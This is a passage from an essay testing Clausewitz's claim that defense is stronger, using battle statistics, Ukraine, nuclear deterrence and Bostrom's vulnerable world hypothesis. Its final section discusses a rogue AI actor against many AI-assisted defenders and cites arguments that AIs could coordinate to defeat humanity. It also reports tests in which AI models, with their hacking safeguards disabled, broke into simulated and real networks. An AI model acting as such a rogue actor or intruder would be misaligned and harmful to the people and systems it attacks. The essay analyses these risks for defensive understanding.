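Lawrence tested the Army manual's version in a 2019 post on the Dupuy Institute's site, using its database of 752 engagements from 1904 to 1991. Most involved forces of about a division, usually 10,000 to 20,000 men. The institute gives force ratios and results for 672 of the engagements. The last column leaves out 102 engagements in which the attacker made only a limited effort.

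| Attackers per defender | Engagements | Attacker won | Attacker won, limited attacks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25–0.49 | 9 | 22% | 25% |
| 0.50–0.99 | 77 | 42% | 52% |
| 1.00–1.49 | 150 | 55% | 62% |
| 1.50–1.99 | 123 | 59% | 66% |
| 2.00–2.49 | 56 | 71% | 80% |
| 2.50–2.99 | 53 | 83% | 83% |
| 3.00–3.49 | 48 | 69% | 70% |
| 3.50–3.98 | 30 | 77% | 76% |
| 4.06–5.87 | 66 | 65% | 73% |
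| 6.06–7.90 | 17 | 88% | 88% |
| 8.20–17.87 | 22 | 100% | 100% |

The engagements in the table add up to 653, not 672. A comparison with the Dupuy Institute's *The World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* (2019) suggests that nearly all of the missing nineteen were Second World War engagements in which the attackers outnumbered the defenders by more than six to one. The figures for engagements between forces of nearly equal size are therefore probably complete.

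Attackers won 69 percent of the time when they outnumbered defenders by about three to one, so the Army manual is wrong if "equivalent strength" refers to numbers of men, though the term could mean something else. The figures near equality matter more for Clausewitz's argument. Attackers won 42 percent of the time when they had somewhat fewer men than the defenders and 55 percent when they had somewhat more, so they presumably won about half the time at exactly equal numbers.

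The limited attacks are a reason for caution about the last column. Of the 17 limited British and American attacks in Italy that Lawrence removed, the defenders won 15 and the other two were draws. Some really were probes by a single battalion, but a general whose attack fails early may call it off and later describe it as limited. Leaving out such attacks would make attacking look easier than it was.

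An analyst decides who won each engagement and separately records whether the attackers advanced. In 20 American attacks on rugged ground in Italy, the Americans advanced in 80 percent but won only 65 percent. A draw doesn't count as a win for the attacker, even if he gained ground. Lawrence (2019), in *The World War I Cases from the Division-level Database*, gives the example of Bazentin Ridge, on the Somme in 1916, where the British advanced but the analysts recorded a draw.

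In *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)*, Helmbold and Khan (1986) had similar trouble with an earlier database of 601 battles. They noted more than 400 errors, gaps and ambiguities, and asked the compilers to clarify how they had chosen the winners. One entry recorded the Brusilov offensive of 1916 as both a stalemate and a victory for the Russian attackers.

The success rate of attacks also varies a good deal from war to war, and most of the division-level figures come from the Second World War. That war accounts for 657 of the 752 engagements in the Dupuy Institute's *The Division Level Engagement Data Base (DLEDB)* (2019), including 192 at Kursk in 1943. In the institute's 243 battles from 1600 to 1900, attackers won 54 percent of the time even when they were outnumbered. But in the American Civil War, attackers who had less than twice the defenders' numbers won only 10 of 40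 battles. In the First World War and a few smaller conflicts of the period, they won about 3 of 18.

The Civil War figures may be the best of these for testing Clausewitz's argument. The two armies had the same weapons and much the same training, and many of their commanders had studied at the same military academy, so differences in quality distort the results less than usual. The defenders' strong record in these battles is considerable evidence for his claim about fighting. But many infantrymen in that war had rifles and could dig in, so the figures are weaker evidence about the armies he knew.

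Helmbold and Khan found that attackers won 61 percent of battles between 1600 and 1973, with no clear trend over time. Attackers also typically lost a smaller share of their men, about 7 percent against 12 percent for defenders.

### Why winning attackers don't refute Clausewitz

Generals choose where to attack. Suppose two equal armies face each other at ten places. At six of them an attacker would have a 20 percent chance of winning, and at the other four, where the defenders are careless or badly placed, he would have a 75 percent chance. A general who had to attack at all ten would win 42 percent of the battles on average. One who attacks only at the four weak places would win 75 percent, and only those battles would enter the records. A historian who reads them may conclude that attacking is easier than defending, even though the defender has the advantage at six of the ten places.

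Counting men also doesn't measure surprise or skill. Dupuy estimated that surprise multiplies an army's strength by 1.5 to 2.5. Skill multiplies strength too, so good troops can attack with fewer men. Around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943, German attacks with 1.18 to 1.87 men for each Soviet failed 6 percent of the time, while Soviet attacks at similar ratios failed half the time.

This kind of choice may also explain why attackers in the table did worse at four to one than at two and a half to one, since an army that expects a hard fight brings more men. In Italy the British attacked with a much larger numerical advantage than the Americans did, and they won only 42 percent of their attacks at odds of between four and five to one.

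Dupuy agreed with Clausewitz. He thought that defending multiplied an army's strength by at least about 1.3, and by more than 3 in the best positions. In the Dupuy Institute's *Tag Combat Power*, he adds that victories by outnumbered attackers mean little until one allows for surprise, troop quality, terrain and the defender's posture, and that after these adjustments the stronger side always wins. The "always" is suspicious, because an analyst who can adjust four or five factors after he knows the result can make almost any winner look like the stronger side.

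Defenders also choose whether to fight. A defender who expects to lose may retreat before a battle, and the records then omit a case in which attacking would have been easy. So the records are biased in both directions, and a supporter of Clausewitz can't assume that they hide a large advantage for the defense. The 55 percent figure neither refutes nor supports his claim.

### Armies that took turns attacking

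A better comparison uses two armies that attacked each other in turn. In the Kursk campaign figures from the Dupuy Institute's *Category Combat Databases*, when the Soviets attacked at about equal numbers, they lost 4.83 men for every German lost. When the Germans attacked at about equal numbers, the Soviets lost about 2.4 men for every German lost (0.41 Germans per Soviet). The loss ratio favored the Germans in both roles, but it was about twice as favorable when they defended.

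If German skill made the same difference in both roles, multiplying 4.83 by 0.41 cancels it out and gives about 2, whose square root is about 1.4. Two armies of equal skill and size would then have lost about 14 attackers for every 10 defenders. Adding up the losses in all the attacks, including those at higher ratios, gives nearly the same answer.

The evidence from Italy is much less consistent. The same calculation for American and German attacks there gives 19 attackers for every 10 defenders if every engagement counts equally, but slightly fewer attackers than defenders if one adds up all the losses first. A few small disasters, such as the American attempts to cross the Rapido River in January 1944, account for much of the difference.

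The Kursk figures also look different when we count victories instead of losses. At about equal numbers, the Germans succeeded in four of their five attacks and stopped seven of ten Soviet ones, so they did no worse attacking than defending. This may be chance, since there are so few cases, or attackers may often have taken the position but lost more men doing it. If so, defending is a more reliable way to save lives than to hold ground.

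An army could test Clausewitz's claim more directly in exercises. Two units of known quality could fight many times over the same ground, with lasers to record hits and a coin toss to decide who attacks. The defenders would need time to dig in, since preparation is part of the advantage he describes, and umpires would have to record both the losses and who held the ground at the end. Because a coin toss picks the attacker, generals' tendency to attack where they expect to win wouldn't skew the results. An exercise can't reproduce the fear of death, though, which may matter more to attackers because they have to leave cover. The nearest equivalent in real battles would be attacks that a government ordered for a fixed date, for reasons unrelated to their chances of success.

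### Do methods matter more than numbers?

The American political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that an army's methods matter more than its numbers or technology. According to the Dupuy Institute's summary of the book, he sorted theories of victory by whether they stressed numbers, technology or the use of forces, and found no solid evidence for any of them.

Biddle thinks that armies learned during the First World War how to survive modern firepower, using methods he calls the modern system. Attackers move in small groups from one piece of cover to the next while artillery and machine guns keep the defenders from firing back. Defenders hide, spread out over several miles from front to rear, and keep a large reserve. If both armies do this well, attacks gain ground slowly and with heavy losses. If only the attacker does, he can break through even without greatly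 outnumbering the defender.

Two of his cases show how methods can produce results that weapons and numbers would not predict. In March 1918 the Germans broke through the British front in France, although defenders with similar weapons had stopped nearly every large attack in the west since 1914. The British had put too many men too far forward. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, but failed to break through a deep defense with reserves behind it.

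Biddle's competent defender closely resembles the one in Clausewitz's model battle. But Biddle gives less support to the claim that defense is stronger in itself, because a defender who doesn't know how to use his advantages may get almost no benefit from them. Biddle is less open than Clausewitz to the objection that this excuses every failed defense as a badly conducted one, since anyone can see before a battle how deep the defenses are and how many men are in reserve.

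### Can anyone measure the offense-defense balance?

Political scientists use the term offense-defense balance for the relative cost or ease of attacking and defending under given conditions. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed to measure it in money. If a defender spends $10 billion on his forces and an attacker would have to spend $15 billion to take his territory, the balance is 1.5. They assume that both sides use their money and weapons as well as possible, so that one army's mistakes don't affect the measure. That makes sense in theory, but real armies do make mistakes, so an analyst has to estimate what two imaginary, perfectly run armies would cost.

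Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, argues that the balance concerns how much better or worse off the same state would be attacking than defending. People often confuse this with the attacker's chance of winning, which may be high just because he is strong. Germany's success with tanks, for example, doesn't necessarily show that tanks favored the offense in the 1930s, as people often say. Germany may have done well because it understood tanks before its enemies did, in which case tanks made it stronger and might have helped it equally on the defensive. This is very close to Clausewitz's comparison of attack and defense with everything else equal.

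Fearon suggests judging the balance between offense and defense by wars between roughly equal opponents. Long wars with few decisive battles indicate that defense is dominant, while short, decisive wars indicate that offense is. By this measure, defense dominated in Europe from 1648 to 1789 and offense was stronger from 1815 to 1914. Yet wars were more frequent in the earlier period. Fearon argues that this is because a strong offense makes war riskier for rulers, who may lose their capital and their throne if they are defeated. When defense is strong, they can fight over border provinces in relative safety.

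This is a problem for Van Evera's argument that belief in the attacker's advantage makes war more likely, though he was writing mainly about what governments believed in 1914. Fearon's finding that either attack or defense stays ahead for more than a century at a time also fits poorly with Clausewitz's history, in which attackers and defenders keep overtaking each other.

But the length of a war is an unreliable measure of how strong defense is. Clausewitz attributed many inconclusive campaigns of the eighteenth century to governments that wanted little and generals who avoided risks. A war between timid armies can last years longer than one between determined armies with the same weapons. Fearon may therefore be measuring the combatants' ambition as well as the strength of defense.

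### Ukraine, 2022–2026

Russia failed to take Kyiv after invading Ukraine in February 2022, even though it heavily outnumbered the defenders north of the city. Its columns advanced from Belarus while most of the best Ukrainian units were in the east. In a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a research institute in London, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues (2022) put the Russian advantage north of Kyiv at twelve to one. Attackers with that kind of superiority won every engagement in the division-level data. But the Russians were stuck on a few roads through woods and marshes, ran short of supplies, and had withdrawn by early April. Civilians helped the defenders by reporting Russian positions.

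Smith warns against treating such a result as proof of a theory. He thinks Kyiv might have fallen if Ukraine had had a less popular leader than Volodymyr Zelensky and the Russians had planned better. A few days of fighting around one city can't settle how strong defense is. They do show that the ratio of troops means little when most of the troops are stuck on the road.

In September 2022, the Ukrainians attacked a thinly held part of the Russian line near Kharkiv and advanced dozens of miles within days. The offensive they began in June 2023 was much less successful.

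In that offensive, the Ukrainians tried to reach the Sea of Azov and cut the Russian-held south in two. The Russians had spent months laying mines and digging several lines of trenches. In November the Ukrainian commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, told *The Economist* that his troops had advanced 17 kilometers in five months. Biddle argued that year that the contrast with Kharkiv fits his theory, because the Ukrainians had broken through a shallow defense at Kharkiv and failed against a deep one in the south.

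Mines and drones are especially effective together. Mines force vehicles into a few cleared lanes, where they have to move slowly. Drones spot the vehicles, often while they are still miles behind the front, and artillery or other drones hit them within minutes. Attackers who mass their forces give the enemy a target, but if they send forward only a few men at a time, they can seldom exploit any gap they find.

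The Russians ran into the same difficulty when they attacked. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Mystics & Statistics*, they took from October 10, 2023, to February 17, 2024, to capture Avdiivka, a town nine miles from the Russian-held city of Donetsk. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated in January 2026 that Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had advanced 15 to 70 meters a day, and that Russia had suffered 2 to 2.5 casualties for each Ukrainian one. Both governments conceal their losses, and Russia's willingness to accept heavy losses explains some of the difference, so the ratio only roughly indicates how much the Ukrainians gained by defending.

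Clausewitz would have expected the defenders to do well, but partly for the wrong reason. He thought they could surprise the attacker because they could hide and the attacker couldn't. Drones now watch both sides, which removes much of that advantage. Defenders still have an advantage because they can stay under cover while the attacker has to cross open ground.

Drones also make the counterstroke harder, since a defender who gathers a large reserve exposes it to attack. Drones help whoever holds the ground, including an invader. The Russians have dug in across roughly a fifth of Ukraine, and the Ukrainians now have to attack to take it back by force.

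## Is defense still stronger when the attacker wants to destroy?

The Russian forces dug in across southern and eastern Ukraine want to keep the land, so they need trenches, roads and garrisons there. In October 2022 Russia also began a campaign of missile and drone strikes on Ukrainian power stations. It can wreck a power station near Lviv without holding any ground there.

Clausewitz built his theory around attackers who want to take possession of something, but he knew that armies sometimes invade just to do harm. In chapter 2 of Book I, he mentions entering a country to levy money from it or lay it waste, in order to increase the enemy's losses. But that invader still wants a favorable peace, and his army still has to march in, feed itself and march back out.

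For most of history, anyone who wanted to destroy a city had to beat its defenders first. The Romans besieged Carthage for three years before they could burn it. The American economist Thomas Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966) that in the First World War the Germans couldn't have killed French civilians by the millions without first breaking through the Allied lines. Since the same defenses protected against both conquest and destruction, Clausewitz had little reason to treat the two separately.

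### Which reasons depend on possession?

The defender keeps part of the possessor's advantage against an attacker who wants to destroy. As long as nobody attacks, he still has his city, whether the enemy wants to own it or burn it. But Clausewitz's defender can give up ground because he may get it back later, and a burned city is still lost after the enemy withdraws.

Retreat into the interior, the method Clausewitz ranked strongest, no longer works against an attacker who wants to ruin the country. A defender who stripped the land, as Wellington did, would be causing the destruction the attacker wants.

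An invader also weakens largely because he stays. A raider who burns a town and leaves needs few garrisons, and a missile crew that never crosses the border needs none. The crew also doesn't need supplies from hostile farmers, so the farmers can't wear it down by withholding them. Civilians can still help the defense by passing on information, as Ukrainians do when they report approaching drones through a phone app.

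In Book I, Clausewitz hopes that the attacker will tire of the war, which can help the defender only if the war has to last. It may still help against an attacker who must bomb a country for years, but not against one who needs only a single blow.

A defender might find allies more easily against an attacker who wants to destroy, because that attacker has no conquered land to promise his own allies and his weapons may also frighten the defender's neighbors. But allies who arrive after the attack can't undo the destruction. Prepared ground still helps the defender wherever the attacker has to cross it.

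Clausewitz starts from the idea that preserving is easier than acquiring. Schelling writes in the original preface to *Arms and Influence*, quoted in the blog post *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), that "it is easier to destroy than to create." Even if both are true, preserving could be easier or harder than destroying. A thief who wants the furniture in a guarded house has to get in, load a cart and keep the goods afterward, while an arsonist needs only a few minutes at one window. Whether the guard or the arsonist has the easier task depends on the house, the guard and how many nights the arsonist can try.

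### One success in twenty tries

Suppose that to conquer a country, an invader has to cross the border, win a battle, take the capital, hold the country and get a peace treaty, and that he has a 70 percent chance at each step. His chance of completing all five is about 17 percent (0.7⁵).

Suppose an attacker who wants to destroy a target can make twenty independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, and needs only one to succeed. The chance that all twenty fail is about 12 percent, so he has about an 88 percent chance of destroying the target, even though the defender has a 90 percent chance of stopping each attempt.

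The destroyer in the example is dangerous mainly because he loses so little when he fails. A conqueror who could make twenty attempts, each with a 17 percent chance, would also almost certainly succeed, but he rarely gets that many because he can lose an army in a failed invasion. The number of steps matters less, since destruction may also take several, and four steps with a 56 percent chance each give about the same 10 percent.

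The 88 percent also depends on the tries being independent, and they often aren't. If all twenty rely on the same suspected weakness, and there is a 10 percent chance that the weakness exists, twenty tries are no more likely to succeed than one. In a milder case, the defenses are equally likely to let through 2 percent of tries or 18 percent. The average is still 10 percent, but the destroyer's overall chance falls from 88 to 66 percent.

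Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. If the defenders have a 50 percent chance of catching him after each failure, he has a 45 percent chance of getting a second try and about a 20 percent chance of getting a third. His overall chance of success drops to 18 percent, almost the same as the conqueror's.

Finally, the attacker may need more than one success. If each try has a 10 percent chance of wrecking one power station, and the country goes dark only when it loses five, twenty tries will cause a blackout about 4 percent of the time. They will still wreck two stations on average, which is serious damage but not enough to black out the country.

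These figures are invented, but they show that defenders have more than one way to improve their chances. To push the destroyer's overall chance below 10 percent by blocking alone, they would have to stop about 199 tries out of 200. They may find it easier to catch him after an early failure or to prepare so that they can survive a few successful attacks.

### Retaliation in place of defense

On August 28, 1944, the British shot down 97 of the 101 German flying bombs that approached England. The other four reached London, which could easily survive them. A year later, one atomic bomb destroyed much of Hiroshima and another destroyed much of Nagasaki.

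In *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie concluded that a country might shoot down nine attacking planes out of ten and still lose its cities. Schelling later stressed that an enemy once had to defeat the army shielding a people before he could do his worst to them, but with nuclear weapons he could do "monstrous violence" without winning first.

Many people concluded that the atomic bomb favored aggressors. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built it, called surprise and terror intrinsic to it. Brodie replied that this assumes the attacker need not fear retaliation. A government that expects to lose its own cities gains little by destroying someone else's. He argued that retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter an attacker, as long as the attacker thinks there is a good chance of it.

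This works only if the weapons meant for retaliation survive the attack. Brodie wanted them scattered over many large reservations, underground where possible, with their own communications and a commander who could act even if the capital was destroyed.

Deterrence of this kind keeps the waiting and the negative aim of Clausewitz's defense, but not the parry. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, compares making a deterrent threat to setting up a trip wire and then leaving the next move to the opponent, with no time limit. There is no parry because a government that has to carry out its nuclear threat has already lost what the threat was supposed to protect.

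If both sides can retaliate after any attack, though, the result is much as if defense were strong. Both can be safe at the same time, and neither gains by striking first. Neither has to match every missile the other builds, because it needs only enough surviving missiles to do terrible damage. Deterrence can also be cheap. In the 1970s the United States spent less than 1 percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack on itself.

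Strategists soon disagreed about how reliable deterrence was. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) argued that it was neither automatic nor impossible, and that it was especially hard to ensure for forces based close to the enemy. Schelling gives the example of two gunfighters who can each kill the other, but only the slower one dies. If a surprise attack can destroy the other side's weapons, being able to hurt the enemy gives each side a reason to attack first.

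A Hoover Institution essay objects that Brodie and his coauthors based a permanent doctrine on the bombing of two flimsy cities that had taken no precautions, and that a bomb of that size may do little damage to a hardened target. The objection is fair for bunkers and missile silos but weaker for cities, since by 1954 the United States had tested a bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

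Brodie also thought an attacker would usually have to invade after the bombing, to seize the remaining launching sites and make the enemy accept defeat. He expected the invasion to be so difficult that it might deter governments from attacking at all. Clausewitz's reasons would therefore still apply to a nuclear-armed state that wanted to win a war, but not to one that only wanted to destroy its enemy.

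Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, as Brodie hoped. But this is a single case, and scholars disagree about how much of it was luck. Deterrence also protects less than a strong physical defense would. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, although most analysts believe Israel already had nuclear weapons.

### Who can't be deterred?

Retaliation works by influencing the attacker's decisions, so it depends on what he wants and believes. Schelling explains that a threat to hurt someone works only if he has something to lose, understands what he must not do, and believes that he will be spared if he complies. The two sides' interests also can't be completely opposed. If the attacker values our destruction more than anything we could take from him, we have nothing to bargain with. Schelling notes that a driver can make another driver give way by risking a collision,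 but that this fails against "an unmanned vehicle."

The defender also has to know whom to punish. Brodie found it almost too preposterous to imagine that the victim of a nuclear attack wouldn't know who was responsible. He had good reasons in 1946, when there were only two or three great powers and an attack would have followed a serious quarrel. His argument doesn't apply to small groups or individuals, who may have quarreled with nobody in particular.

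In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American news offices and two senators, and five people died. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on its main suspect, a government scientist, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Threatening retaliation could not have done much to deter further attacks during those years, because nobody knew whom to threaten.

Governments can still threaten the people who shelter or supply such an attacker, and the United States overthrew the Taliban in 2001 for protecting al-Qaeda. The attacker may also give up if he expects to fail. But he will expect to fail only if the defenses are good, so this kind of deterrence can't replace them. Against someone who is hidden or doesn't care what happens to him, the defender must rely on physical protection, which Brodie thought impossible against atomic bombs.

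### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion, using a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Governments could hardly have kept this secret or confiscated all the glass. Most people would never have used such a bomb, but Bostrom thinks that out of billions, hundreds would each have destroyed at least one city.

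He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He argues that states today can't reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, or cooperate with each other when their vital interests are at stake. There are also always a few people, whom he calls "the apocalyptic residual," who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

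The number of destroyers matters because catching one doesn't stop the others. If the defenders have an even chance of catching a destroyer after each failure, he has the 18 percent chance of success calculated earlier. With ten destroyers working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 percent.

How many attackers it takes to destroy civilization depends on how much harm each can do. Bostrom compares two cases in which five people with modest skills need a year to make a weapon. If the weapon is one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a disease that can kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably not last more than a few years, because one group would be enough.

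Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 reply titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more skeptical. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers, though people often warn of this. He also worries that reasoning from extreme and unlikely cases leads to bad policy.

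The lack of a trend is a good reason to doubt that the world has been growing more vulnerable. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, which concerns a discovery nobody has made yet. In Bostrom's story, the physicists' discovery would have surprised anyone who had been tracking deaths from dynamite. But the hypothesis is also very hard to test, because it is compatible with any number of safe years.

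Protecting against such discoveries may be dangerous too. Bostrom thinks general protection would require watching everyone in the world all the time, and he describes a system in which everybody wears a monitoring device called a "freedom tag." In the forum thread *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a reader of a draft took this as an extreme hypothetical and worried that journalists would report it as a recommendation. A government with that much power could become tyrannical and might drive more people to the kind of hatred it was supposed to guard against.

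### What a destroyer still has to do

Real nuclear weapons are much harder to make than the ones in Bostrom's story because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. Bostrom adds that even if bombs were easy to make, one person would find it very hard to build hundreds and get them to hundreds of cities without being caught.

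Someone who wants to cause large-scale destruction usually has to obtain materials or knowledge, make something that works, and bring it to the target. At each stage he has to enter surroundings that other people know better and can prepare in advance. Suppliers can vet their customers, for example, and laboratories their staff. Bostrom suggests that a few closely watched companies could sell the most sensitive biological services, so that customers wouldn't need to own the machines. Knowing and preparing the surroundings is Clausewitz's advantage of ground in its wider meaning, and it doesn't depend on the attacker wanting territory.

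Each new obstacle also lowers the destroyer's chance of success. If one more obstacle stops half of the attempts that would have succeeded, his chance on each attempt falls from 10 to 5 percent, and his chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts falls from 88 to 64 percent. A second obstacle like it lowers the chance over twenty attempts to 40 percent. Obstacles help more if they also expose him, or if each new attempt takes him months to prepare.

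Obstacles don't help much if the attacker can go around them, for example by finding a careless supplier in another country. They also matter less if the dangerous part becomes easy, as in Bostrom's story. Defense therefore isn't stronger against every attacker who wants to destroy. Its chances are best when the attacker needs several difficult steps, can't easily repeat them and has to succeed many times to do lasting harm.

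The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a lot of money and several trained scientists, and it tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. It never got a nuclear weapon, and its biological attacks caused no known deaths. It did make nerve gas, which it released in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. The police spent months suspecting a local man who had reported the poisoning. The cult was still free the following March, when it attacked the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

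## Which of the reasons hold for many AI-assisted defenders against one rogue actor?

Aum Shinrikyo was one cult in a country of more than 120 million people, nearly all of whom would have wanted to stop it. Some people hope a similar imbalance will protect the world from dangerous AI. They imagine one rogue actor that has a capable AI, or is one, and wants to cause great harm or seize power. Thousands of companies, governments and private citizens oppose it, with AI that is about as good and far more money and computing power between them.

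Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, expects smarter, well-behaved AIs to take down badly behaved ones, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, thinks this would often fail. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do whatever a capable person can.) He argues that attacking may be easier than defending, that people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and that the good ones may lack resources. Holden Karnofsky, in the Cold Takes blog essay *AI could defeat all of us combined*, doubts that the attacker would stay weak. He argues that AIs no smarter than people could come to outnumber us and control more resources, and could then win if they worked together.

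Clausewitz's theory concerns only part of LeCun's hope. A side with a hundred times its opponent's resources would expect to win even if attack were the stronger form of war. If Clausewitz is right, the defenders also get more out of their resources than they would by attacking.

The defenders' total spending can be misleading, though. Suppose 1,000 firms each spend $100,000 a year on security and the rogue actor spends $1 million. Together the firms spend a hundred times as much as the actor, but the actor can use its whole million against one firm and outspend that firm ten to one. The Austrians and Prussians had the same trouble with their thin line of posts in the Vosges. But if one firm finds a way to block the attack, the other 999 can copy it for very little, which no mountain garrison could do. So much depends on whether the defenders share what they learn and act on it.

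### Who knows the ground better?

Most of the current evidence comes from computer networks. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage there and nine that defenders do. He concluded that the subject is too varied for a single answer about whether AI will favor attackers or defenders. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large panel of experts, also left the question open.

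Lohn's first argument for the defense is about terrain, which is Clausewitz's ground in its wider sense. Defenders decide which programs run, which machines can talk to each other and who may log in. They can change all this while an intruder is looking around, and they can watch almost anything on their network without hiding it. They can also run a large AI on their own hardware, while an intruder has to use a small program on the victim's machine or send data back and forth, which may reveal the intruder.

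But the attacker may be able to study this ground in private. Most companies run much the same software as thousands of others, so a rogue actor can get a copy and spend months searching it for flaws without anyone noticing. Lohn quotes a former head of the US National Security Agency's hacking team, who said his people took the time to know a network better than its designers did.

In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe worked out what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in searching for software flaws. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, summarize the result: more investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, and the defender when both invest a lot. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but any fixed piece of software has a limited number of flaws, so a thorough enough defender can find and fix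 them all.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a program has ten dangerous flaws and each side independently has the same chance of finding each one. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
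| 99% | 9% |

If AI raises both sides from 10 to 50 percent, the defenders are worse off, even though their AI is as good as the attacker's. They end up safer than they started only if both sides rise above 90 percent. Real software also keeps changing, and every new feature can add flaws. Lohn expects AI to produce much more code for defenders to protect.

Defenders are finding software flaws at a record rate. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). That could mean either that few flaws are left or that a great many are.

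A recent British test suggests that even careful defenders remain vulnerable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that followed many of the best security practices and had no deliberate weak spot. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for the newer of the two. As recently as April, AISI had reported that a model had, for the first time, got through an easier simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

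AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results describe roughly what a rogue actor could do with such a model, rather than what an ordinary customer could do. A fairer test of Clausewitz's claim would give the defender the time to prepare that he assumes, by letting one copy of the model spend a week securing the network before another copy attacked it.

Defenders may also be able to do better than search for flaws, by proving that certain flaws are absent. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and the startup Theorem had the AI model Claude write mathematical proofs about 123 widely used software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover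 239 points at which testers feed data into these programs. They guarantee that no input under 64 megabytes will crash the program, provided the real computer behaves like the model of it used in the proof.

Within those limits, the guarantee holds however clever the attacker is, unlike the advantage of high ground in Clausewitz's account. But it doesn't cover stolen passwords or badly configured servers. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Proofs about libraries wouldn't have stopped most of this, since, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, the models mostly used basic means, such as exposed login details.

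Ground therefore favors defenders who can inspect and rebuild their systems and do so before the attack. A hospital that depends on old software it can't change benefits much less from owning its network, because the attacker may know the software's weaknesses better than the hospital does.

### More defenders, more targets

Clausewitz's villagers helped the army by telling it where the enemy was. Companies help each other in a similar way when one discovers a new hacking tool and others update their security software to recognize it, often automatically. Lohn adds that attackers contribute too, because other hackers often target them and the security software on their own machines may detect new techniques.

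But each additional company is another target, and many are easy ones. Murphy and Stone call these easy targets trailing-edge organizations, meaning firms that run old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install fixes. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

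Murphy and Stone argue that these firms got away with weak defenses because skilled attackers were scarce. If breaking into a small firm takes $20,000 of expert labor and yields $5,000 on average, criminals have no reason to try. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the firm becomes worth attacking, even though its defenses are no worse than before.

The British evidence from autumn 2026 is broadly consistent with this. At the start of November, the NCSC's experts hadn't yet seen attacks rise in step with the discovery of new flaws. Three weeks later, as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency announced a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Some of these may have replaced attacks that criminals would have made anyway. The attackers used cheap models to exploit well-known weaknesses, and the agency thought that standard precautions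 could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. That is encouraging for companies that take the precautions, but many had known about them for years without taking them.

Lohn thinks the slower firms may eventually be able to hand the work to an AI. If expert-level AI becomes widely available, a small firm could be as well protected as a large one, or better, because it has fewer systems to defend. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, said in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's AI can detect whether it got in, and a failed attempt usually breaks nothing the attacker cares about. A defender's AI works on systems that people are using, so a bad fix can shut down the company it was meant to protect. Chismon added that company directors would see little difference between that and a shutdown caused by an attacker. Someone therefore has to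 approve each step the defender's AI takes.

This disadvantage comes partly from habit and law, so it could shrink as companies learn which repairs they can safely automate. For now, it weakens the assumption that equally good AI helps both sides equally.

### What if everyone relies on the same AI?

Having many defenders helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Lohn warns that if a few AI systems write or protect most software, a weakness in one could expose many organizations at once. He also notes that companies already share a lot of code and rely on the same few large suppliers, and that they could instruct an AI to vary its methods.

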